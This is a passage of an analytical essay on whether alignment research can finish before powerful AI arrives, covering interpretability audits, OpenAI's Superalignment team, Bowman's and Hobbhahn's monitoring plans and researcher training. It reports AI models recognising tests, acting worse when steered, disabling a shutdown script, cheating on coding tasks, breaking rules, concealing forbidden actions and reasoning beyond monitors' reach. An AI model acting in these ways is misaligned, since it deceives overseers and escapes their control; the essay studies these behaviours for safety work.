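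The remaining proposal was to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei believed that this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it waiting for interpretability to catch up. In the simple model from the first section, if the median wait is three years and the leading countries could hold back for two years once powerful AI was within reach, the chance that five-year work finishes in time would rise from about 31 to 50 percent. For ten-year work, it would rise only from about 10 to 16 percent.

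In a footnote to the essay, Amodei doubts that even companies within democracies would slow down, given how much money is at stake, unless compelling evidence of danger emerged. He thinks interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. This is a problem for the plan, because interpretability research may have to succeed before companies slow down enough to give it the time it needs.

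### Audits before release

Five months later, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) described what the company believed was the first audit of a leading language model's internal activity before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from late in training, and used it to find which features had grown stronger between an early version and the final one. In scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, features for fake or fictional content had grown more than almost any others.

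The model's written answers supported the same conclusion. It never misbehaved in one set of 100 scenarios, but in more than 80 percent of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Its good behavior there was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

To find out what the model might do if it treated a scenario as real, the researchers used activation steering, adding a chosen direction to a model's activations or subtracting it while the model runs. They got one direction by recording the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting those for "The following is a real scenario", and took others from the sparse autoencoder. In the case that Google DeepMind's team cites, suppressing these directions raised misbehavior in the 100 scenarios from zero to roughly 8 percent. In another test, the model had to build a content filter without using a set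 of real users' data. Normally it did not use the data, but when the researchers suppressed the feature for fake content, it did so and noted that this broke the rules.

Even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Anthropic's previous models, so awareness of tests explained only part of its improvement. The features were also poor predictors of when it would misbehave without steering. The researchers found no sign of strategic deception, but they called their search "far from airtight".

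By the measure of lead time used so far, sparse autoencoders took about two years to go from the first papers applying them to language models to production use. The lead time is at least five years if we count from the discovery of circuits in image networks. Some of that time was unavoidable, because researchers couldn't study strong awareness of being tested until it appeared, and Nanda and colleagues say nobody had seen it before 2025. The two-year figure also slightly overstates the contribution of sparse autoencoders. They helped reveal the problem, but the steering direction that worked best came from a single pair of prompts.

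Anthropic recommended that such audits become a standard part of safety testing and has continued them. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), internal signs of concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware it was crossing a line as it acted, whereas researchers could not have ruled out an innocent mistake from its behavior alone.

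### Two teams turn to nearer goals

Long before these audits, some people who expected AGI soon doubted that interpretability would be ready for it. In 2023 one critic compared the field to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing basic particle physics two hours before someone switches it on. The critic was glad the research was happening, but mainly as a bet on longer timelines.

By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had given up hope that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In December, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had changed its aim accordingly. It would now pick problems that matter for making AGI go well, and judge methods by whether they help with a concrete task on today's models, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

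Timelines were one reason, because the team thought AGI was likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it especially valued work that would be useful by then. However, it said it would want quick feedback from experiments even if AGI were 20 years away, and its other reasons don't depend on timelines. Progress toward full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents. Models had also begun to show behavior worth studying, such as hints of scheming.

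Nanda and colleagues also think they wasted time. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Better scores on this measure didn't show whether the method was useful. They learned much more when they tried it on practical tasks. For example, they had expected detectors built from a few features to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but once researchers knew what they wanted to study, simpler methods usually worked better. Earlier practical tests could therefore have sped up this part of the agenda without more researchers.

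The team's favorite simple method was to read what a model writes while it reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, the researchers read its reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. After they added an instruction that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

This approach depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop ways of monitoring activations directly.

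Lindsey also announced in the post that Anthropic's own interpretability team had moved over the past year toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main goal had long been to understand neural networks fully. It changed direction partly because Anthropic needed people who could work out why Claude models had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

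Some researchers think this kind of change gives up the most valuable work. One critic replied to Nanda and colleagues that the greatest scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. On this view, work chosen for its usefulness within ten years will never produce a real understanding of intelligence. Others answered that most progress comes in small steps and that these can greatly reduce the danger. Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important insights may come from undirected work and want part of the field to continue it, though members of their team disagree about how much.

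The choice depends partly on how useful partial understanding is. Chris Potts defended the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* with examples of useful results. In 2013, two researchers used a new way of explaining image networks to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of circuits that continue patterns later led to better designs for language models. But these results made AI more capable, so someone worried about short timelines may not welcome them. The audits and the probes of internal activity in Anthropic's newer safety classifiers are better examples for safety, and neither needed a complete account of how the model works.

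### How close Anthropic is to its 2027 goal

In 2026 Anthropic repeated its auditing experiment under harder conditions, using a new method called natural language autoencoders. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which encourages informative descriptions.

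The auditor again had to find the chocolate-loving model's hidden motive, but this time without the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new method, and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed most of the time, and it was looking for a single fault that researchers had planted. A method that "can reliably detect most model problems" would have to do far better, and Anthropic has about a year left before the end of 2027.

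The method has already been useful on real models. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, 16 percent of the time the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. In ordinary conversations, the figure was under 1 percent. Anthropic used the method in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release. But the descriptions sometimes include invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training.

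Full reverse-engineering is much further off. Nanda and colleagues listed several obstacles in December 2025:

- Superposition remains a problem, especially when a network spreads a concept over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave errors when they rebuild activations, and these errors show no sign of disappearing. Larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones missed.
- When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, which hides its role.
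- Modern agents take many steps and use outside tools, so there is far more to explain than a single answer.
- Some researchers design networks to be understandable from the start, but these methods look too expensive for the leading models.

Twenty months of Amodei's 5 to 10 years have passed, so if his estimate was right, reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI is still about three to eight years away. With a median wait of three years, the simple model gives it a 15 to 46 percent chance of arriving in time, compared with 71 to 89 percent for work that pays off in 6 to 18 months. These odds make the change at Anthropic easy to understand, but they don't include how much each kind of work would achieve. A quick method that finds most ordinary faults could still miss a model that is good at hiding its aims.

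## Technical plans written to a deadline

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed their aims once powerful AI looked close. Other alignment researchers have started from a date and asked what could be ready by then. Between 2023 and 2025, people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, a smaller safety organization, published plans of this kind. OpenAI hoped to finish the deep research before its deadline. The others mostly doubted that anyone could finish it in time, and looked for ways to do without it.

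### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which it thought might arrive before 2030. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had already secured on the problem over those four years.

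The team did not plan to do all the research itself. It would build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. But people first had to be able to trust this automated researcher, so the team wanted to:

1. train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, by having other AI systems help with the judging and by studying how lessons from easier tasks carry over;
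2. check the result with automated searches for bad behavior and for suspicious internal activity;
3. test the whole process by training misaligned models on purpose, to find out whether the checks would catch them.

OpenAI set a demanding standard for success. Its evidence had to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the team had solved the problem. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT without that method meeting any such standard.

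The team published its first paper five months later. It concerned the mistakes that people will make when they supervise a model that knows more than they do. A model trained on their answers might copy the mistakes, or it might use what it already knows to work out what they were trying to teach. Nobody had a superhuman model to test this on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman system. For each task they did the following:

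1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it answer new questions.
2. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

If the small model's accuracy is *W*, the accuracy of the large model it taught is *S*, and the accuracy with a perfect teacher is *C*, the share of the gap that the large model recovers is

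(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

For example, if the small model gets 60 percent of the questions right, its student gets 70 percent, and the perfectly taught copy gets 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matched its teacher would have recovered none of it.

The results varied a lot between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 recovered about 25 percent of the gap when its teacher was the smallest model. The figure rose to nearly 80 percent when the team added a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its confident answers even when the teacher disagreed. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, but those with teachers closer to their own size could recover more than 40 percent. Training in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped.

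The worst results came from the task closest to real alignment work, training a reward model to predict which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer. Large models usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20. Training them first on the conversations without the ratings added another 10 to 20 percent. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tested several ways to improve on the basic method, and only the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently.

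Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why even these figures might be too hopeful. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also probably read human answers to similar questions during its original training, which made its knowledge easier to bring out, but nobody will have written down a future model's superhuman knowledge. The researchers partly tested the second concern with image models that had learned without labels, and these still recovered 40 to 60 percent of the gap.

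After five months, OpenAI's team had a good way to measure progress on a hard problem, but *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) called its methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products. The set-up did make faster work possible, because it needed no human labelers and worked with any pair of models, including cheap ones. The company also offered $10 million in grants to bring in outside researchers, and AI agents have since worked on the same problem.

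### A team that lost its resources

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, with more than three years left of its four-year schedule. Sutskever left and Leike resigned in the same week, and the company moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Kahn (2024) reported much the same in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said the company had never explained how to calculate the share. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November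 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but their account fits what Leike said publicly.

Superalignment therefore lost its resources long before it ran out of time, which makes it poor evidence that four years is too short for such a program. It does show that a project has to keep its support until it is finished, which the simple model in the first section leaves out. Suppose, as an illustration, that any research program has a 20 percent chance each year of losing its leaders or its computing power. A four-year program would then have a 41 percent chance of keeping both. If the median wait for powerful AI is three years, this risk lowers the program's chance of finishing in time from 40 to 16 percent, and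 a one-year project's chance from 79 to 63 percent. Unreliable support, like short timelines, hurts long projects more than short ones.

A firmer commitment might have fixed this, but more researchers would not have. OpenAI's public promise about computing power was a company policy, and so a form of governance, but it was hard to hold OpenAI to it because the company had never defined what it meant.

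The Decoder reported that John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, would take over Leike's role. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. OpenAI still does alignment research. According to its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science*, one team publishes its results and builds promising techniques into the models the company deploys. This work should produce usable results sooner than the original program, but it may do less to solve the problem of systems that people cannot supervise.

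OpenAI also kept the idea of an automated researcher, which it now hopes to have by March 2028. Under the 2023 plan, building that researcher was only the first step, and the company hoped to solve the whole problem by July 2027.

### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) what an AI company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He thought that date plausible. His median forecast was that AI would replace top researchers at the leading companies in 2027, and he expected the systems of 2026 to do eight-hour engineering tasks reliably. That was not far off, judging by the research assistant that OpenAI announced in September 2026. However, over six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that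 OpenAI's researchers gave to agents.

With so little time, Hobbhahn did not plan on major breakthroughs in interpretability or in supervising systems smarter than people, only on better versions of existing tools. He thought governments might turn some voluntary commitments into law or require outside audits, but he expected no major treaties and no larger legislation in the United States or Britain. In both fields, then, he assumed that small improvements might arrive in time but large ones probably would not. The first section's argument against legislation applies this reasoning only to laws.

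Hobbhahn thought that a company would have to meet at least two conditions to avoid a probable catastrophe:

- It must keep its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, safe from theft by the time AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise an outsider could take a model and run it without any of the company's safeguards, or the model could copy itself elsewhere.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming, meaning that it must not pursue hidden aims without the company detecting or stopping it.

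If a company met both, it could use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of human researchers' safety work in under a year, and apply the results to the next system.

Without breakthroughs, the remaining technical work is mostly careful monitoring. Hobbhahn proposes that companies keep models' written reasoning readable, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses or made high-stakes ones five times as expensive. Other AI systems would monitor that reasoning along with the models' actions and internal activity. Researchers would also study when models scheme, test whether the monitoring works, and prepare safeguards that would work even if a model's reasoning became unreadable. Those safeguards matter more now that newer models' reasoning has become harder to monitor.

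He still wanted some people to work on deeper questions, but gave this lower priority because "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". He also wondered whether researchers should stop running most experiments and instead write a hundred project proposals for future AI systems to carry out. He had not thought this through, but adopting it would change which human work counts as urgent.

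Even the quick measures take time to put in place. Hobbhahn doubted that a company could reach the highest level of security in two or three years, and some protections it would need by then might take years to develop. He also thought AI companies probably couldn't develop the military-like safety culture he wanted on such timelines. His own plan contained a conflict, he pointed out, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning.

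### Bumpers in place of understanding

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a similar approach in more detail in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thought that nobody was likely to understand alignment well enough before AI could automate much of AI research. Developers should therefore expect to make mistakes, and concentrate on noticing and correcting them:

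1. Start with a model that has learned only from large amounts of text.
2. Train it to be helpful, honest and harmless with existing methods, such as human feedback and Constitutional AI.
3. Audit it several times along the way, using many different techniques at once.
4. If an audit finds a warning sign, look quickly for the cause, for example in the training data.
5. Go back to an earlier stage of training, change whatever seems to be responsible, and try again.
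6. Repeat until no warning signs are left. If the model keeps failing in the same way, change the plan and explain why alignment seems out of reach.
7. Release the model gradually and keep monitoring it, returning to step 4 if a serious problem appears.

Anthropic had already done a small version of this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions of the model, found that they cheated on coding tasks by getting high scores without doing the work properly, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

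Bowman's plan assumes that ordinary training fails often enough to make the audits necessary, but succeeds often enough for a few repetitions to produce an aligned model. It also assumes that some known technique would reveal any misalignment serious enough to cause irreversible harm. As evidence for this, Bowman said that auditors in Anthropic's experiment had found a planted motive by several independent routes, and that researchers had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed.

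Researchers might not know of such a case because their tests missed it. Bowman answered that a deceptive model would face immense obstacles, such as recognizing real opportunities among many artificial ones and planning without revealing anything in its written reasoning or internal activity. Some of these obstacles have since become smaller, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed by recognizing tests. But internal audits helped researchers notice that it did so, and his argument for using many different techniques therefore still has some force.

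Bowman acknowledges that this approach mostly abandons any hope of a principled argument that a model is safe, of the kind an aerospace engineer could give for an aircraft. Also, a developer that keeps retraining a model until it passes the tests may select one that is good at passing them, whether or not it is safe.

A small calculation shows how serious this could be. Suppose that each round of training produces an aligned model with probability *a*, that aligned models always pass the tests, and that a misaligned model passes with probability *e*. The first model to pass is then misaligned with probability

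(1 − *a*)*e* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*).

If training works half the time and 1 percent of misaligned models pass the tests, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is about 1 percent. If training works only once in a hundred attempts, the same tests leave that chance at about 50 percent. A developer that has failed many times therefore has reason to distrust a model that finally passes, because the failures suggest that its training rarely works.

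As with safety methods in general, using several tests helps a great deal if they fail independently. Six independent tests that each miss one misaligned model in ten would cut that 50 percent to about one in ten thousand. Bowman thinks a developer with a full set of excellent tests might safely go through thousands of rounds, but that with only two or three tests, a handful of rounds could be too many. However, a model that can detect when it is being tested might pass most of the six for that same reason.

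Warning signs may also be ambiguous, since an AI's odd action can be a mistake or part of a plan. Bowman expects the method to start failing once AI becomes much better than people at reasoning, and hopes that automated researchers will have found something better by then. He also concedes that aligning even a human-level model might be extremely slow and expensive, with each new attempt discarding a costly stretch of training. In that case, the technical plan could work only if competition and regulation left developers enough time.

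So Bowman's technical plan depends on governance if alignment turns out to be hard. He also adopts the plan partly because regulation is lacking. He argues that this, together with competition and the benefits of powerful AI, means developers cannot count on being able to wait for a deeper understanding.

### DeepMind's "anytime" approach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) aims for a safety plan that would be usable even if work on it were cut short, much as an "anytime" algorithm gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped. The Google DeepMind team was very uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so it concentrated on safeguards that a company could quickly add to its existing way of building models.

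The team planned two lines of defense against misalignment. The company would first try to train an aligned model, using AI systems to help people judge its work and searching for situations where it behaves badly. In case that failed, the company would also limit the model's access and monitor what it does. If powerful AI came early, the company could use whichever parts were ready.

This is a sensible answer to uncertainty about the date, because nobody has to choose between a plan for 2027 and one for 2035. But a safeguard that fits easily into current training may not work. To judge difficult answers, for example, the team suggested a form of debate, which still had important problems after seven years. Shah and colleagues described their plan as a roadmap with many open problems, and thought interpretability still needed basic research before it could do what they wanted.

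They also assume that general abilities won't make large, sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, so they can learn something about the next generation of models from tests on the current one. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. If AI speeds up research enough, several generations could arrive within months, leaving people very little time to react. In that case the team expects AI to take over more of the safety work, but it treats automation as a way to speed up research, whereas OpenAI made automation the main goal.

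This plan, too, gives up deeper research for speed. The team accepts that some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but doubts they would be ready in time. The main plan leaves out three long-term areas of research that the team still calls worth funding: the theory of how ideal agents reason, the science of why deep learning works, and mathematical proofs about AI systems. It also sets aside the new risks of superintelligence, the problem OpenAI had wanted to solve in four years.

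Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. If one company protects its models against misuse and another does not, a criminal can use the less protected one.

### How much the plans concede

For quick, practical work, these plans are a good answer to the objection that research will arrive too late. A company can run audits and monitoring on the models it has today and improve them later, as Anthropic has done. Hobbhahn, Bowman and the DeepMind team largely accept the objection for deeper research. They want it to continue, but none of them counts on people finishing it before AI can do the work of top researchers.

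How much is lost by postponing deeper alignment research depends on whether AI can take it over. If automated researchers could do a century of safety work in a year, a few years of human effort beforehand would add little to the total. But the first automated researchers would have to be honest, or at least unable to sabotage the work, and people would have to recognize good results. A deeper understanding of alignment would help most with those tasks, so the plans save time by postponing research that could show whether it was safe to postpone.

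These plans also don't show that people with short timelines should give up on governance. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that he assumed governments would not react in time, and sketched a plan for the opposite case, in which technical tools are not enough and governments have to act. It would include demonstrations of dangerous abilities, briefings for senior officials, preparation for emergencies, and ways to verify that companies or countries follow the rules. Much of this work could also be useful before any law passed. The commenter thought it hard to predict how the US government would respond, since it has sometimes moved suddenly on national security, as with the Patriot Act, which became law about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

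## Training alignment researchers

Bowman's repeated audits and Hobbhahn's monitoring would both need people who know how to do them. Someone who decides today to work on alignment has to learn the field, do a first piece of research and find a job before contributing much. If that takes three years, short timelines count against training for alignment work as much as against drafting a bill.

### A newcomer's path through MATS

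Many newcomers go through MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit fellowship that pairs them with mentors from AI companies and research groups. *Autumn 2026*, from MATS, describes a full-time program of 10 to 12 weeks. Each fellow works on a research project, meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, writes a research plan midway and presents the results at the end. Promising fellows can get funding for another 6 to 12 months, and about three quarters continue, according to MATS (2026).

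MATS accepts people with no experience of AI safety, but few applicants get in. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports that 2,210 people completed applications for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120, or one in eighteen, got offers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, Labenz noted that applicants have a realistic chance only if they can show some research.

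Suppose a newcomer starts an introductory course in December 2026, spends the following spring and summer on a small project, and applies to MATS in September 2027. MATS closed applications for its next cohort on 6 September and will start the program on 19 January. If it keeps the same calendar a year later, the newcomer will finish the main program in April 2028, a month after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. A full extension would last until about April 2029. With a median wait of three years, the simple model in the first section gives a 73 percent chance that the main program will end before powerful AI arrives, and a 58 percent chance that the extension will.

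The newcomer spends about nine of the first sixteen months preparing, more than four waiting for the program to start, and less than three in the fellowship. Someone who already has research to show could skip the preparation, apply in the round that opens on 17 December 2026, and finish in August 2027.

Fellows can produce something useful before they finish, because they train by doing research. MATS counts more than 215 publications in the past four years, and 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. But a paper often takes longer than the twelve-week program. In an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, just over a third of the 33 respondents from the latest cohort had published since the program, compared with nearly three quarters of the 30 from the cohort before (MATS, 2026). Successful alumni are probably more likely to answer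 the survey, so the true shares may be lower.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is similar, but its mentors are all researchers at one company. It lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent of fellows have published work from the program and that over 35 percent of fellows in past cohorts joined the company full-time. In an earlier announcement, Anthropic put the share with papers at over 80 percent. The program may have become less productive as it grew, or recent fellows may have had less time to publish.

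One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made this a key part of the safeguards for its more dangerous models. Applicants to the program don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, but they should have strong programming skills.

A doctorate, the traditional route into research, commonly takes three or four years in Britain and five or more in the United States. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in September 2027 would finish in 2032, and under the simple model there is only a 26 percent chance that powerful AI will not have arrived by then. Students usually publish long before they graduate and can take a fellowship along the way, so a doctorate is a better choice than this figure suggests. It is still a poor choice for someone who plans to do useful work only after qualifying.

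### A small field with too few supervisors

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most recent broad count of people in the field, estimated the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in governance and other nontechnical work. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 and 100. The numbers are partly guesses based on staff lists and published work, and some readers who know the organizations thought them too low.

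The analysis estimated that the number of technical staff was growing by 21 percent a year and the number of nontechnical staff by about 30 percent. A group that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

years, which gives 3.6 years for technical staff and 2.6 for the others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) cites slower growth, 10 to 25 percent a year, for the effective altruism community, a movement that has supplied many of the field's researchers and much of its money. At those rates, doubling takes between about seven years and three. Someone with a three-year median therefore shouldn't expect normal growth to produce a much larger field in time.

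Training programs have grown faster than the number of jobs. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical safety fellowships that year, several times the technical staff in the 2025 count. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what kept organizations from growing, and found a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so even organizations with money to spend tend to hire people who can already work alone.

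More fellowships won't quickly produce more supervisors, because it takes years of research to become a good one. Research managers could take over some of the supervision, since they can keep projects moving without being outstanding researchers. Organizations could also get better at choosing people. MATS (2026) found that application materials explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who was admitted, but not how mentors later rated them. Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship, though the candidates would produce less research.

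### Which arrival date should a newcomer plan for?

Kidd has worried that newcomers adopt short timelines, drop everything and take up research that might pay off quickly, although many lack the skills to make much difference that soon. He advises them to:

1. write down how likely they think it is that AGI will arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042;
2. write a plan for each date, as if they were certain of it;
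3. estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe;
4. multiply that estimate by the probability of the date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

The years were chosen when 2027 was further off, and anyone can substitute others. After doing the exercise, someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely year may still plan for 2032, because five more years of learning would let them achieve far more.

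The last step is flawed because a plan made for one date can also do good if AI arrives on another. Suppose a student thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034. Starting research at once would do 1 unit of good if AI arrives in 2028 and 3 units if it arrives in 2034. Taking a doctorate first would do no good if AI arrives in 2028 and 3.5 units if it arrives in 2034. If the student scores each plan only on the date it was made for, starting at once has an expected value of 0.5 units and the doctorate 1.75. Counting both dates raises the value of starting at once to 2 and leaves the doctorate at 1.75, so the student should start at once.

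One reply to Kidd was that people overestimate how long it takes to become useful. A few people have made real contributions within their first year, and several respected senior researchers have only a few years' experience. But most of the fast starters already knew machine learning, so they are better evidence of how quickly engineers can become useful than of how quickly complete beginners can. Another point in the reply was that an extra person matters more in a field of 300 than in one of 1,500, which favors contributing early over spending years on preparation.

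Forethought's note makes a similar comparison for people who already have skills or money. It considers what a given effort would achieve if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. On the shortest timeline, Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than money, because even with tens of billions of dollars available, there would be little time to start projects or to train and onboard researchers. People who can begin useful work immediately might therefore do best to plan for an early date, while donors should plan for a date closer to 2035.

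Two Forethought researchers also estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if the automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition gives a small group a better chance to seize power. If the two dates are equally likely, someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more in that case. The estimate multiplies a series of guesses, and the researchers admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. But their point about talent doesn't depend on the estimate, and it gives a novice little reason to plan for 2027.

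Oscar Delaney, who commented on a draft of the note, has sorted some kinds of work by the timelines they suit:

- Policy and governance work inside AI companies can matter even on very short timelines.
- Work on US government policy matters on almost all timelines.
- Policy work in China, and in influential countries other than China and the United States, matters more on medium and long timelines.
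- Building up one's own career or recruiting others to the field also suits medium and long timelines.

Delaney thinks people with the same forecast should often make different choices. For example, an employee of a leading AI company should focus more on the next few years, and a high-school student on later ones. He lists training new researchers among the slower options and some governance work among the fastest, because a company can change its own rules without waiting for a legislature.

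### Do more researchers make the work go faster?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish in anything like a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person able to lead research starts a new line of research instead of speeding up someone else's. He tried to get several such people to lead work in the same direction and failed.

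Soares illustrates the danger with an example. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 years of one person's work. Many people can do 900 of those years in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. Four groups could work on these problems at once, but no number of recruits would finish in less than 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years, even if it also completes the 900 years of parallel work.

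Critics replied that different directions are useful when nobody knows which will succeed. If each line of research has the same chance of succeeding every year and takes 30 years on average, ten independent lines will produce a first success after three years on average. This assumes that a line could succeed almost immediately. If every line needs at least *m* years, the average wait for the first success among *n* lines is

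*m* + (30 − *m*)/*n*.

If the minimum is ten years, ten lines of research take 12 years on average, and a thousand still take slightly more than ten. Extra researchers help a lot until the average time is close to the minimum, so the disagreement is largely about how long that minimum is.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why the answer varies between fields. Two factories with the same equipment can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that discover the same thing have achieved little more than one team. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that a lack of researchers and other resources has usually held back technology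 more than the difficulty of dividing the work has. This counts against Soares's view as a claim about research in general, but alignment may be an exception.

The Human Genome Project is a good example of work that people could divide. Laboratories in several countries sequenced different stretches of DNA and combined the results, finishing in 2003, two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule. But more people and money don't always help. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent the 1980s trying to build a new kind of computer for AI and fell far short of its aims. People also remember large projects that succeeded more readily than ones that failed, so they can easily overestimate what a larger team can do.

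Some alignment work can be divided among many people, and some has to wait for earlier progress. Hundreds of people could attack Anthropic's safety classifiers at the same time, but work on human feedback had to wait for better language models. Soares himself thinks that studying how current models behave is easier to divide up than searching for new theoretical concepts. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether alignment needs those concepts.

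If alignment needs 25 years of serial work, nobody will finish it in three years, whatever a newcomer with short timelines chooses to do. The newcomer's research can help only if work that can be divided among many people is enough to solve alignment, or at least provides more time. According to the MATS interviews, employers currently want people mostly for this kind of work. But most of the technical organizations expect founders of new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI agents take over routine experiments. Someone who spends those two years learning to run such experiments may find that employers no longer need the skill.

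### Policy staff

Governance also needs trained people, and one of the best-known programs, the Horizon Fellowship, puts them to work in government soon after selection. It places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Placements last up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). According to Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* (2026), more than 80 fellows had taken up placements since 2022 and 35 more would follow in 2026. Horizon has found a placement for every fellow and says a large majority stay in policy or public service afterwards.

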